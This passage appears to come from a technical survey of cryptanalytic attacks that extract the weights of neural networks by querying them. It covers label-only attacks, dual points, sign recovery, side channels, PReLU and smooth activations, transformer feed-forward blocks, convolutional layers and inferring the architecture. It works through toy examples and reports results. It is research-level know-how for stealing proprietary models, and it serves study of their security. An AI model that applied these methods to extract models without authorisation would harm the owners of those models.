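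| Queries | about 930 million | about 300 million | – |
| Relative error | at most 3.6 × 10^−4 on 73% of inputs | at most 3.0 × 10^−5 on 75% of inputs | – |

In the wider MNIST network, the attack recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures in layer 7, too imprecisely to determine their signs. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers, the same method recovered at least 93% of the weights that matter in each deeper layer, including layer 8. The difference must come from errors and gaps in the earlier recovered layers. Liu and colleagues name floating-point imprecision as the main remaining limit on complete extractions.

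The percentages in the table refer to a box in which every input coordinate runs from −1,000 to 1,000. The box is this large so that most neurons would switch somewhere inside it. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 occupy only a small part of it, so the 73% does not measure how well the copy would do on real images.

Liu and colleagues also report recovering 99.90% of the CIFAR-10 network's effective weights, meaning those that can influence the output somewhere in the box. This figure mostly reflects the first layer, which contains 24,576 of the network's 25,104 weights because the input has 3,072 coordinates. The attack recovered between 90% and 95% of the effective weights in layers 3 to 8, and between 85% and 93% in the last four hidden layers of the narrower MNIST network. Coverage, the share of inputs at which no missing weight has any effect, is a more useful measure. It was 73.5%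 for the CIFAR-10 network and 74.8% for the MNIST network, close to the shares of inputs on which the copies were accurate.

A single missing weight can cause most of the loss in coverage. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, one unrecovered weight came from a neuron that was on for 98% of inputs. The missing weight affected the next neuron's output on 23% of the box, and coverage of that layer fell to 75%.

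Liu and colleagues sort the missing weights by cause. Many have no effect inside the box, because the two neurons they connect are never on together there. Others are missing because the attacker collected too few critical points. In the 16-neuron-wide network, again with the correct earlier layers supplied, doubling the number of points from 3,000 to 6,000 reduced these from 25 to 7 and raised coverage from 71% to 80%.

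The remaining weights are "unreachable", and more points do not help with them. A network with one input x shows how this can happen. Let two first-layer neurons have the values x and x − 2, and let a second-layer neuron have the value

ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) − 1.

This neuron switches only at x = 1, where the second first-layer neuron is off, so the weight of ReLU(x − 2) can't be recovered from that critical point. The weight still affects the output wherever x is greater than 2. Queries could recover it in this example, since the slope of the output doubles at x = 2, but the signature method uses only the second-layer neuron's own critical points. The narrower MNIST network had eight such weights. One of them, in layer 7, affected 11% of inputs.

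These networks are far smaller than the 256-neuron-wide CIFAR-10 classifier on which Canales-Martínez and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, tested only sign recovery. That classifier has 65,536 weights between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers, compared with 64 in the eight-neuron-wide networks. In the 256-neuron-wide network with 16 hidden layers, Liu and colleagues attacked only the signatures of one layer, so none of these experiments is a complete extraction at that width.

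### Filling the gaps by training

An attacker who recovers only part of a network could train the rest by distillation, in which a copy learns to reproduce the original's answers. Biswas and colleagues start from the weight directions an extraction has found, search for signs for them that make the copy's labels match the original's, estimate the biases and fit an output layer. They then train the missing weights while keeping the recovered directions fixed.

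The method is meant for an attacker who sees only class labels, but the experiments gave it access to gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. They also used the true weights to correct the scale of recovered directions and, in some networks, to decide which directions to accept. In one network with 256 hidden neurons, 142 directions passed the checks when the program could read the gap between the class scores, but only 24 passed when it couldn't.

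The two largest tests used CIFAR-10 classifiers with four hidden layers and 832 hidden neurons. One used ordinary ReLUs and the other used leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero.

| | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions recovered | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 |
| Same label as the original, combined method | 56.40% | 58.29% |
| Same label as the original, distillation only | 50.33% | 52.86% |

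Starting from extracted directions helped by five to six percentage points, but even with 97% of the directions in place, the copy disagreed with the original on more than 40% of inputs. About half of the recovered signs were wrong, which is no better than guessing.

Conversely, the attack recovered only 139 of the 256 directions in a smaller ReLU network trained on artificial data, but the copy gave the same label as the original on every evaluation input. In a separate run on this network, fitting the output layer alone raised agreement from 14% to 100%. In another test, Biswas and colleagues stopped the initial sign-recovery step from reading the original's weights. The share of correct votes fell from 69% to 46%, but the finished copies still agreed with the originals on 99.7% of inputs on average. On easy tasks like these, matching labels are very weak evidence that an attacker has recovered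 the weights.

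## Extraction from class labels alone

Every attack so far has used the network's numerical output. In the hard-label setting, the attacker receives only the label of the winning class. The label is the same on both sides of almost every critical point, so the attacker usually can't tell when they cross one. They can detect only changes of label, and have to work out the weights from the shape of the surface where the label changes.

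### What a label reveals

A classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes consists of the inputs where their scores tie for the highest. The difference between two scores is piecewise linear, so the boundary is flat wherever the activation pattern is constant and can bend only where a neuron switches.

Suppose the toy network has three scores, 0, f − 3 and 2f − 9. The label is then "low" if f is below 3, "medium" if f is between 3 and 6, and "high" if f is above 6. Each of the two boundaries has one bend.

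| Boundary | Where only z1 is on | Where both neurons are on | Bend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low–medium | x2 = 2x1 | 4x1 − 5x2 + 4 = 0 | (2/3, 4/3) |
| medium–high | x2 = 2x1 − 1 | 4x1 − 5x2 + 1 = 0 | (1, 1) |

An attacker finds a boundary by bisection. The input (−1, 0) is labeled low and (0.4, 0) is labeled medium, so the label changes between them. Repeatedly querying the midpoint narrows the interval around the boundary at (0, 0), and 50 queries locate it to about 15 decimal places. With raw outputs, the attacker needed only five queries to find a critical point to more than 20 bits of precision, whereas a label provides at most one bit per query if there are two classes.

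The attacker can also use bisection to find the direction of the boundary's normal, the vector perpendicular to it. From (0, 0), the attacker steps 0.1 along x1, then searches along x2 and finds the boundary 0.2 away. So the boundary runs in the direction (1, 2), and its normal is some multiple of (2, −1).

This normal is already the signature of z1, because in a network with one hidden layer the normal is a weighted sum of the weights of the neurons that are on, and here only z1 is on. Places where only one neuron is on are rare in wider layers. If 20 neurons were each on half the time, independently, only about one input in 50,000 would have exactly one neuron on.

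At ASIACRYPT 2024, Yi Chen and colleagues presented the first cryptanalytic attack on ReLU networks that needs only class labels. It recovers signatures from points on the decision boundary. Carlini, who led the 2020 attack, presented a faster one with Chávez-Saab and other colleagues at EUROCRYPT 2025. Their paper, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, explains that the 2024 attack needs only a polynomial number of queries but takes exponential time, because it tries every combination of signs in a layer. The 2024 attack also handles only two classes, and its signature step runs in polynomial time only for networks with very few hidden layers. Yi Chen and colleagues tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons, such as 1024-2-2-1.

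### Dual points

Carlini and colleagues base their attack on dual points, inputs that lie on a decision boundary and are also critical points of some neuron. In the toy network, the dual points are the bends at (2/3, 4/3) and (1, 1), where z2 is zero. An attacker finds one as follows:

1. Choose two random inputs with different labels, and use bisection to find a boundary point between them.
2. Step away from that point in a random direction and use bisection again to find a second boundary point.
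3. Follow the straight line through the two points until it leaves the boundary. The place where they separate is the dual point.
4. Find the boundary again just past the bend, and measure its normal on both sides.

The line through (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.2), x2 = 2x1, follows the low–medium boundary as far as (2/3, 4/3). At (1, 2), further along the line, f is 1 and a small step to either side no longer changes the label.

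The fourth step requires many queries because each normal takes a separate bisection for every input coordinate but one. For an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, the two normals at a single dual point require 6,142 bisections.

### From dual points to signatures

With raw outputs, the attacker obtained a neuron's weights by subtracting the gradients on the two sides of its boundary. From labels alone, the attacker learns the directions of the two normals but not their lengths. At (2/3, 4/3), the gradients of f are (6, −3) and (4, −5), which differ by −2 times z2's weights. But the attacker knows only that the normals are multiples of (2, −1) and (4, −5), so they cannot subtract one gradient from the other.

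But they can work out where the two flat pieces of boundary meet, an intersection that Carlini and colleagues call the dual space. The switching neuron is zero at every input in the dual space, so its weights must be perpendicular to every direction along it. For a first-layer neuron in a network with d inputs, the critical hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions and the dual space has d − 2, so one direction in the hyperplane is still undetermined. With three inputs, for example, the dual space is a line, and the critical plane could be at any angle around it. A second line from another dual point of the same neuron fixes the plane.

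In the toy network, the dual space is a point. The dual points (2/3, 4/3) and (1, 1) lie on the line x1 + x2 = 2, which gives the signature (1, 1) and the bias −2, matching the weights and bias of z2.

The attacker can also use dual spaces to tell whether two dual points belong to the same neuron. With three inputs, each dual space is a line. Two arbitrary lines in three dimensions almost never lie in a common plane, so two that do very probably come from the same neuron. With more inputs, the attacker checks whether the two dual spaces together span every direction. If one direction is missing, that direction is the neuron's signature.

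For a deeper layer, the attacker uses the recovered layers to translate each dual space into changes in that layer's inputs. Neurons that are off in the previous layer output only zeros, so some directions are always missing. The attacker therefore counts the previous-layer neurons that are on at either dual point. If the two dual spaces together span fewer dimensions than that count, the points match. As with partial signatures, the attacker needs enough points that each previous-layer neuron is on for at least one of them.

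Carlini and colleagues found that rounding errors produce false matches with a probability of about one in a million. Under the 2020 rule, a single false match could join two neurons. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept a group only if every pair of points in it matches. In their tests, checking points three at a time as well removed all the remaining false matches.

The toy network also has a neuron, z1, that this method cannot find. The network's output is positive only where z1 is on, so z1 is on everywhere along both decision boundaries and has no dual points. Its weights still affect the slope of both boundaries. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can fail for neurons that don't help shape the boundary, but consider this unlikely in normally trained networks.

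### Signs from distances

The Neuron Wiggle compares how much the output changes on the two sides of a neuron's boundary. An attacker who receives only labels cannot measure those changes, so Carlini and colleagues measure distances instead.

The attacker starts at a dual point of the target neuron and moves along the decision boundary in the direction that changes the neuron's value most, first on one side and then on the other. On each side, they measure the distance to the point where a neuron in a later layer switches and bends the boundary. The target neuron adds to the changes in later layers only where it is on, so later neurons should usually reach zero sooner on that side. For example, if a later neuron has the value −6 and rises by 1.2 per unit of distance on one side and by 1 on the other, it switches after 5 units on the first side and 6 on the second. The attacker takes the side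 with the shorter distance to be the one where the target neuron is on.

The attacker cannot infer the sign from a bend caused by a neuron in an earlier layer or in the target layer. The attacker can recognise these neurons from their recovered signatures, and either continues past the bend or discards the point. The last hidden layer has no ReLUs after it, so for that layer the attacker instead measures the distance to another decision boundary.

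The method takes a majority vote because any one comparison can be wrong. A rough calculation gives an average speed about √2 times higher on the side where the neuron is on, but the measured ratio was about 1.2 in the middle layers of a trained classifier. To reach 99% confidence, the attacker needs about 10 votes if all of them agree, 100 if 65% agree and 1,000 if 55% agree.

### The CIFAR-10 test

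Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a 3072-256(3)-64-10 CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 52% accuracy. They recovered all 832 signs correctly.

| Hidden layer | Dual points at which later values changed faster on the correct side | Dual points per neuron | Time for the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 96% on average, 64% for the worst neuron | 1,142 | 2.5 hours |
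| 3 | 82% on average, 59% for the worst neuron | 1,275 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 100% | 876 | 40 minutes |

The times add up to about 8.5 hours on a 256-core machine, an estimate based on processing 64 neurons at once. After the first run, 13 neurons in layers 2 and 3 had confidence below 75%, so Carlini and colleagues tested them again with new points. Extra votes are useful here because the correct side had the advantage even for the worst neuron in each layer. In the networks Foerster and colleagues studied, however, the votes for some neurons consistently favoured the wrong sign.

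Signature recovery took about 16 hours on the same machine with additional graphics processors. Most weights were accurate to at least 18 bits. The first layer needed a few thousand dual points, while later layers could need millions because some neurons were almost always off.

These were tests of the attack's components, since Carlini and colleagues relied on information that labels would not provide:

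- They calculated the normals from the network's own weights.
- They left out the time needed to group the dual points by neuron, which they expected to take weeks if done naively.
- They supplied the exact weights of all earlier layers when attacking a layer.
- They gave the sign test its starting points and the normals there.

They describe the work as a proof of concept and leave a complete label-only attack to others. It shows that each step can succeed on a network of this size, but not that errors stay small enough for the steps to work in sequence. In the raw-output setting, Liu and colleagues found that errors in previously recovered layers stopped their attack in the seventh layer of a much narrower network.

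### Faster grouping

Grouping is slow because the attacker has to compare dual points in pairs, and each comparison requires finding the rank of a large matrix. For n dual points and a layer with d inputs, the work grows as n²·d³. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large matrix with one that has four rows.

At a dual point, the two unscaled normals differ by a multiple of the switching neuron's weights, so the weights must lie in the plane that the normals span, whatever the normals' true lengths are. If two dual points belong to the same neuron, their planes share the direction of its weights.

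Suppose a neuron has four inputs, and the attacker measures the normals (1, 0, 1, 0) and (4, 4, 2, 2) at one dual point and (0, 1, 0, 1) and (2, 5, 0, 3) at another. Each pair of normals spans a plane. The first plane contains ½(4, 4, 2, 2) − (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 0, 1). The second contains (2, 5, 0, 3) − (0, 1, 0, 1) = (2, 4, 0, 2), which has the same direction. The planes meet along (1, 2, 0, 1), so this is the neuron's signature. If the two dual points were unrelated, the four normals would almost always be linearly independent, and the planes would share no direction.

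In deeper layers, the attacker first converts the normals into the coordinates of the target layer and keeps only the entries for previous-layer neurons that are on at both points. The test needs at least four such neurons, because four vectors with fewer than four entries each are always linearly dependent. If there are too few degrees of freedom to convert a normal exactly, the attacker has to approximate the conversion. In the algebraic attack's tests on the CIFAR-10 architecture, the smallest singular value of the four-row matrix, which measures how close its rows are to being dependent, was below 10^−8 for pairs from the same neuron and close to 1 for other pairs.

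A second method computes one approximate signature per dual point, so each comparison is a single dot product. It relies on the fact that different neurons' weights tend to be nearly perpendicular in wide layers. With either method, the work grows on average as n·d³. For one set of 2,000 dual points, the second method reduced the grouping time from about 847 hours to about a minute.

The table gives the times for recovering signatures. Zirui Chen and colleagues measured only the 55 minutes in the last column and estimated the other times by timing a small sample of comparisons.

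| Network | Layer | Signatures recovered | Time with new methods | Time with original grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-64(4)-10 | 1 | all 64 | 3 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 64-64(4)-10 | 2 | all 64 | 4.2 hours | 1,479 hours |
| 64-64(4)-10 | 3 | 26 of 64 | 6.6 hours | 1,080 hours for 25 |
| 3072-256(3)-64-10 | 1 | all 256 | 6.4 hours | 826,000 hours |
| 3072-256(3)-64-10 | 2 | 238 of 256 | 4.2 hours | 94,000 hours |

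The estimate of 826,000 hours, or 94 years, exaggerates the gain because it assumes 100,000 dual points, while Carlini and colleagues needed only a few thousand for the first layer. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of points, so with a tenth as many points the estimate would be about a hundred times lower.

On the smaller network, the attack recovered these signatures from labels alone. The second layer took about 1.8 billion queries for 300,000 dual points, or roughly 6,000 per point. This is close to the expected count, since each point requires two normals, each normal takes 63 bisections, and each bisection takes nearly 50 queries.

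Chen and colleagues again calculated the normals from the true weights on the larger network, so 100,000 dual points took only about 7 million queries, or 72 per point. At 50 queries per bisection, measuring the normals through labels would take about 300,000 queries per point, or 30 billion in total. Faster grouping reduces computation but not the number of queries, so it would do little for an attacker limited by an online service's query rate. Chen and colleagues also extended the attack to convolutional networks.

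### The output layer

The output layer has no ReLUs, so it has no dual points and the 2025 attack does not recover it. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, this leaves out only 650 of the 935,370 parameters, but a copy needs them to produce labels. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, LATINCRYPT 2025) gives a polynomial-time method for this layer. It also gives faster methods for layers narrower than the one before, and applies its methods to some networks trained on CIFAR-10. According to the survey of earlier work in the algebraic attack paper, one of these methods adapts SOE, the sign method based on a system of equations, to the hard-label setting.

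The toy network shows why labels are enough to recover the output layer. Suppose the attacker knows both hidden neurons and wants an equation p·ReLU(z1) + q·ReLU(z2) = r for the low–medium boundary. At the boundary points (0, 0) and (3/2, 2), the hidden values are (1, 0) and (2, 3/2). These give p = r and 2p + 3q/2 = r, so p : q : r = 3 : −2 : 3. The boundary is therefore 3·ReLU(z1) − 2·ReLU(z2) = 3, or f = 3.

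Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number, or adding the same function to each, leaves every label unchanged. A hard-label attacker can therefore recover the output layer only up to these changes, however many labels they collect.

### Does the attack stay polynomial in deep networks?

The polynomial-time claim assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. Ito and colleagues dispute this assumption for deep networks. In their trained 20-layer networks, the chance of observing a switch in the neurons that switch most rarely fell exponentially with depth. These networks classified 94.7% of test images correctly on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, so the problem also occurred in networks that had learned their task.

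To measure how much damage a missed always-on neuron does, Ito and colleagues left one out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. They collected ten million dual points and used up to 50 for each neuron. The angle between the estimated and true signatures shrank as they added points, but then levelled off. Each doubling of the network's width reduced the remaining error, which is proportional to the square of the angle when the angle is small, by a factor of between about two and three. However, an attacker cannot choose the target's width, and the test assumed that the attacker could still group the dual points correctly.

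Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers the missing neuron's effect from dual points in the next layer. If the neuron is always on, its ReLU does nothing, so its value is an affine function of its layer's inputs. The attacker can therefore include those inputs directly in the equation for the next layer.

The toy network's second-layer neuron, z3 = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 3, shows how this works. Suppose the attacker knows z2 but has never seen z1 switch. They look for an equation of the form

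p·ReLU(z2) + q1·x1 + q2·x2 + r = 0

that holds wherever z3 is zero. At (0, −2), (1, 0) and (4/3, 1), ReLU(z2) is 0, 0 and 1/3. The three points give p = 1, q1 = 2, q2 = −1 and r = −2, up to a common factor. The coefficients 2 and −1 are the weights of z1, which the attacker has recovered without finding any of its critical points. The bias of z1 has merged with that of z3, since 1 − 3 = −2. The attacker does not need the sign of z1 either, because the copy contains no ReLU for it.

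This copy is correct only where z1 is on. At (0, 5), z1 is off and the true z3 is zero, but the formula gives −4.

If several neurons in the layer are always on, the attacker can recover only a weighted sum of their weights from one next-layer neuron. The attacker therefore repeats the calculation for at least as many next-layer neurons as there are always-on neurons. The sums do not give the weights of each neuron, but a copy of the network can use them in place of the original weights because ReLU does not change the output of a neuron that is always on.

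Grouping becomes harder because some of the values in the new equation depend on others, and any two dual points would pass the ordinary test. In networks trained on MNIST, Ito and colleagues could distinguish matching groups from false ones with three dual points for layers 128 or 256 neurons wide, and with four for layers 64 wide. Searching all groups of three takes time proportional to n³, so they recommend finding one reliable group first and adding points to it one at a time.

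They then applied the method to networks whose fourth layer contained 1, 2 or 13 always-on neurons. The recovered vectors gave the correct number of these neurons and spanned a space within an angle of about 10^−8 of the true one.

Whether extraction takes polynomial time therefore depends on how accurate the copy must be. Suppose the attacker treats k neurons as permanently on or off, and each leaves that state on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With exact arithmetic, the copy is right on at least a fraction 1 − kε of inputs, which is 99.99% for 100 such neurons and ε = 10^−6. An attacker who accepts a small, fixed fraction of errors can identify these neurons with a number of queries roughly proportional to k divided by that fraction. To make the copy correct on every input, the attacker would have to find switches that become exponentially rare with depth or never occur. The objection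 thus refutes the claim for exact copies of deep networks but does not rule out polynomial-time extraction of approximate ones. Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the original entirely theoretical, because they assume that the attacker can measure dual points without noise.

### Reading neuron states from a device

An attacker who has the device running the network may be able to measure more than the output labels. Coqueret and colleagues combine hard-label extraction with a side channel, a physical effect of the computation that leaks information. They read the states of individual ReLUs from the device's electromagnetic emissions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* credits them with extending cryptanalytic extraction beyond fully connected networks.

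Knowing whether a neuron is on removes the main restriction of the hard-label setting, because the attacker can then find critical points away from the decision boundary. In the three-class toy network, z1 has no dual points, but it is off at (−1, 0) and on at (0, 0). Bisecting between these inputs on the neuron's state finds the critical point (−1/2, 0). A second search between (0, 3) and (2, 3) finds (1, 3). The line through these critical points is 2x1 − x2 + 1 = 0, and the neuron's state on either side also gives its sign. The attacker no longer needs a majority vote, but must know which measured signal belongs to which neuron. This search still cannot recover a neuron that never switches.

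An attacker needs only one bit to read a neuron's state, but needs far more detailed measurements to recover the weights directly from a side channel. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulates such a direct attack using power consumption and counts the traces (recordings of a computation) it needs. Without noise, fewer than ten traces were enough to recover an AES key. To match the original's accuracy, a copy of an eight-layer convolutional network took 5,000 traces and a copy of an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer took more than ten million. These figures do not show how many measurements an attacker would need to read a single ReLU reliably, but a bisection of 50 steps needs 50 correct readings, so noise would increase the number of measurements there too.

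## Other activations, convolutional layers and unknown architectures

Most attacks described so far assume a fully connected ReLU network whose layer widths the attacker knows. Each assumption supports a particular step, and since 2025 researchers have replaced many of those steps.

### Activations that let negative values through

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a fixed slope s. In a parametric ReLU, or PReLU, training sets a separate slope for each neuron. Both functions bend at zero, so the search for critical points works as before. Chen and colleagues show that the signature calculation also works. The gradient jumps by (1 − s)·c·w instead of c·w, and the extra factor becomes part of the signature's unknown scale.

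Since no neuron outputs zero over a whole region, a single critical point can reveal all of a neuron's incoming weights. But the attacker then needs an independent equation for each weight, which is impossible if the layer supplying the neuron's inputs is wider than an earlier layer or the network's input. In ReLU networks, the width can roughly double before this problem arises, because about half of the neurons are off at any point. With a larger increase, the 2020 attack fails too, as Chen and colleagues confirmed by running its code on a 10-30-30-1 network.

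PReLUs disrupt sign recovery more. Freeze relies on the output staying the same on one side, which doesn't happen with a PReLU. The Neuron Wiggle picks the side on which the target neuron contributes more, but with a slope of 0.9 the two contributions differ by only a tenth. Chen and colleagues tested the Neuron Wiggle on a 784-210-210-1 network that distinguishes handwritten 9s from 2s, with all slopes above 0.9. It got 48 of the 210 signs in the second layer wrong, and testing up to 4,000 critical points per neuron corrected none of them.

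The attacker also has to find the slopes, and can use them to determine the signs. Suppose z1 in the toy network has a PReLU with slope 0.5, and the attacker has recovered x1 − x2/2 + 1/2, which is half of z1. They solve for the output coefficients on each side of the neuron's boundary, as in SOE, and find that this neuron's coefficient is 6 where the formula is positive and 3 where it is negative. The slope is the ratio 3/6 = 0.5. Slopes are assumed to be below 1, so the larger coefficient must belong to the side where the true neuron is positive, which means the recovered sign is right.

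Chen and colleagues' second method is more precise. It uses the identity

PReLU(z) = max(z, 0) + s·min(z, 0)

to split each neuron into two, one passing positive values and the other negative values. If a neuron in the next layer gives the first a weight of a, it gives the second a weight of s·a. The attacker recovers both weights from critical points in the next layer, and compares them to get the slope and the sign. The slopes then benefit from the refinement that corrects the weights. On a 64-32-32-1 network, this reduced the largest error in any recovered parameter from about 0.002 to about 5 billionths.

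The largest image classifier they extracted was a 784-60-1 network. For networks with two hidden layers, they shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels. With 784 inputs, the refinement failed for some neurons and the attack could not recover the deeper layers. They saw the same failure in large ReLU networks, so PReLU is probably not the cause.

The sign has a definite answer only because the slopes are limited. With slope 0.5, 3·PReLU(z1) is the same function as −1.5·PReLU(−z1) with slope 2. Both give 6 when z1 is 2 and −3 when z1 is −2. If slopes can exceed 1, an attacker can choose either version. In *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in the hard-label setting using an equivalence they call flip-and-scaling, presumably this one. They also remove the restriction on widening layers. When a layer is wider than its input, its values obey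 fixed linear relations; for example, three neurons fed by two inputs can't all vary independently. Ma and colleagues count these relations and adapt signature recovery to them. They tested the attack on several hundred expansive networks.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers more functions, including HardTanh, which is flat outside an interval and so bends twice, and the step function, which jumps.

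### Smooth activations

The sigmoid, GELU and SiLU have no sharp bend, so the attacker needs something other than critical points. SiLU, for example, is z/(1 + e^−z), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for very positive z, like a ReLU with a rounded corner.

Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, attack networks whose activation functions become nearly linear outside a narrow region. They use the gradients on either side of this region, which differ by approximately c·w, as they do across a ReLU's boundary. They also use the higher-order derivatives, which are nonzero inside the region.

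To see what these derivatives contain, replace the toy network's ReLUs with SiLUs. The second derivatives of the output form a matrix called the Hessian, and each neuron contributes

c·φ''(z)·w·wᵀ

to it. Here c is the neuron's outgoing weight, φ'' is the second derivative of the activation, and w·wᵀ is the matrix of all products of two incoming weights. At (−19/3, −35/3), z1 is 0 and z2 is −20, so z2 is far from its corner and contributes almost nothing. The second derivative of SiLU at zero is 1/2, so the Hessian has the rows (6, −3) and (−3, 1.5). Both are multiples of z1's weights, (2, −1).

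According to Asselineau and colleagues, the signatures for several smooth activations are easier to recover than those for ReLU. An attacker can also work out which activation function the network uses. The main limit is that the function must have nearly linear zones, and one that curves everywhere, such as a sine, has none.

The corners also overlap when many neurons are near zero at once, and the Hessian is then a sum of many contributions. One such sum does not determine the individual weights, but several different sums can. Give the SiLU version of the toy network its earlier second output, in which both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1. At (1/3, 5/3), where z1 and z2 are both zero, the two outputs have these Hessians:

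| Output | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (5, −4) | (−4, 0.5) |
| Second | (2.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1) |

Neither matrix alone shows the weights of a single neuron, but combinations of the two do. The first plus twice the second has the rows (10, −5) and (−5, 2.5), which are multiples of z1's weights. The first minus three times the second has (−2.5, −2.5) in both rows, which is a multiple of z2's weights.

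Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, apply this idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They attacked the feed-forward blocks, which alternate with attention layers, in small image classifiers. Each block had 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, and they assumed that the attacker can query it directly. Measuring all the second derivatives at one input takes 2·64² + 1 = 8,193 queries. Each query returns every output, so the attacker can form any number of different sums without further queries. Hasan and Vassilev formed 16 sums and searched numerically for 128 weight directions consistent with all of them.

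The average cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, or angles of about 23 and 20 degrees, which is far less precise than the ReLU attacks. After the block's remaining parameters were trained on further queries and the copy was put into the original classifier, the classifier gave the same label as before on more than 92% of test images. Everything outside the block was still the original network, so this figure is only weak evidence of how accurate the block's weights are.

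### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small list of weights, called a kernel, along its input. Take four inputs and the kernel (2, −1), with no bias. The layer computes

y1 = 2x1 − x2, y2 = 2x2 − x3, y3 = 2x3 − x4.

A convolution that slides the filter (2, −1) over four inputs has a weight matrix with rows (2, −1, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1). Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore treated a convolutional layer as a special kind of fully connected layer, and stated that their attack applies to it without changes.

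The repeated entries make the attacker's work easier. A fully connected layer of this size has 12 separate weights, while the convolution has only two. A critical point of any of the three neurons reveals the whole kernel up to scale, and the three neurons share a single unknown sign. Real layers have several kernels, each producing one channel of outputs, so the attacker has to find one sign per channel.

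The zeros make it harder to merge partial signatures. The first and third neurons have no weights in common positions, and neighbouring neurons share only one. Even two critical points of the same neuron may reveal few of the same weights. With a 3-by-3 kernel applied to one channel, which has nine weights, two points share just over two visible weights on average if each input is on half the time, independently. The attacker needs at least two for any comparison. The attacker can compensate by shifting signatures found at different positions so that their kernels line up, and then merging them. Signs are also harder to test one neuron at a time, because changing x2 changes both y1 and y2.

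In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) recovered one signature and one sign per channel from class labels alone. They attacked ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that use average pooling, which replaces each small group of outputs with its average. Averaging is linear, so it adds no bends. The extracted copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input tested. The attack requires a known architecture and assumes that the correct weights are among the candidates it keeps.

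### Max-pooling adds its own bends

Many convolutional networks use max-pooling instead, which keeps only the largest value in each group. Suppose a pooling step follows the ReLUs in the example and keeps the larger of the first two outputs. The network can now bend where y1 and y2 are equal and positive, although neither neuron switches there. The jump in the gradient is a multiple of

(2, −1, 0, 0) − (0, 2, −1, 0) = (2, −3, 1, 0).

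An attacker who mistakes this for a neuron's signature recovers a neuron that does not exist. Pooling also hides some real switches. When y1 crosses zero, the output changes slope only if y2 is negative, because otherwise pooling keeps y2.

But the extra bends also reveal the kernel. At x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and x3 = −1, y1 and y2 are both 3. If the unknown kernel is (k1, k2), the tie means that

2·k1 + k2 = k1 − k2,

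so k1 = −2·k2 and the kernel is a multiple of (2, −1). A shared bias would cancel from this equation, so the attacker would need a point where a neuron switches to find it.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this approach developed. In the raw-output setting, Chen and co-authors first used pooling ties to recover convolutional weights, and a later attack extracted deeper VGG-type networks, which stack many small convolutions. Other researchers have extracted networks with average pooling and with max-pooling from labels alone.

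### Inferring the architecture

All of these convolutional attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Jiashuo Liu and colleagues show that the positions of the zeros in the recovered weight vectors reveal it. In the example, the vectors have nonzero entries at positions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, so the attacker can conclude that the layer is a convolution with a kernel of length two that moves one position at a time. A fully connected layer would normally have no zero weights. If the layer padded its input with zeros, some neurons at the edges would have fewer nonzero weights than the rest. The number of different kernels gives the number of channels.

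Pooling also leaves a pattern: the tie between y1 and y2 produces a vector with nonzero entries at {1, 2, 3}, which shows that the pooling step compares these two neurons. The attacker can collect such pairs to work out the size and spacing of the pooling groups. Liu and co-authors recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, from raw outputs and from labels. The attacker already computes these vectors to find the weights, so learning the architecture took only a few more queries and slightly more time.

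In a fully connected network, the zeros come from guessing the wrong layer width. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* describes an attack that first guesses that a layer has one neuron, then increases the guess by one each time. For each guess, the attack keeps that many of the largest groups of matching signatures and tries to recover the next layer from them.

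If the guess is too high, some of the groups come from deeper neurons or numerical errors rather than from the layer. Suppose the layer has two neurons, the attacker has recovered three, and a neuron in the next layer has the true weights (3, 2). The attacker calculates how three small steps change the three supposed neurons and measures the effect of each step.

| Change in the three supposed neurons | Measured effect |
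| --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 5 |

The only weights that fit all three measurements are (3, 2, 0). The zero shows that the third neuron is not in this layer, so the width is two. If the guessed width is too low, an omitted neuron contributes different amounts at different critical points, so the calculated weights usually differ from point to point.

The zero test works only if the changes in the false neurons are not a combination of the changes in the real ones. This was true with high probability in the paper's experiments. The attack also sorts the groups by size, on the assumption that the false ones are smallest, and checks for zeros at the end of each vector. If a deeper neuron produced a larger group than a real neuron did, its zero would appear earlier and the test could give the wrong width.

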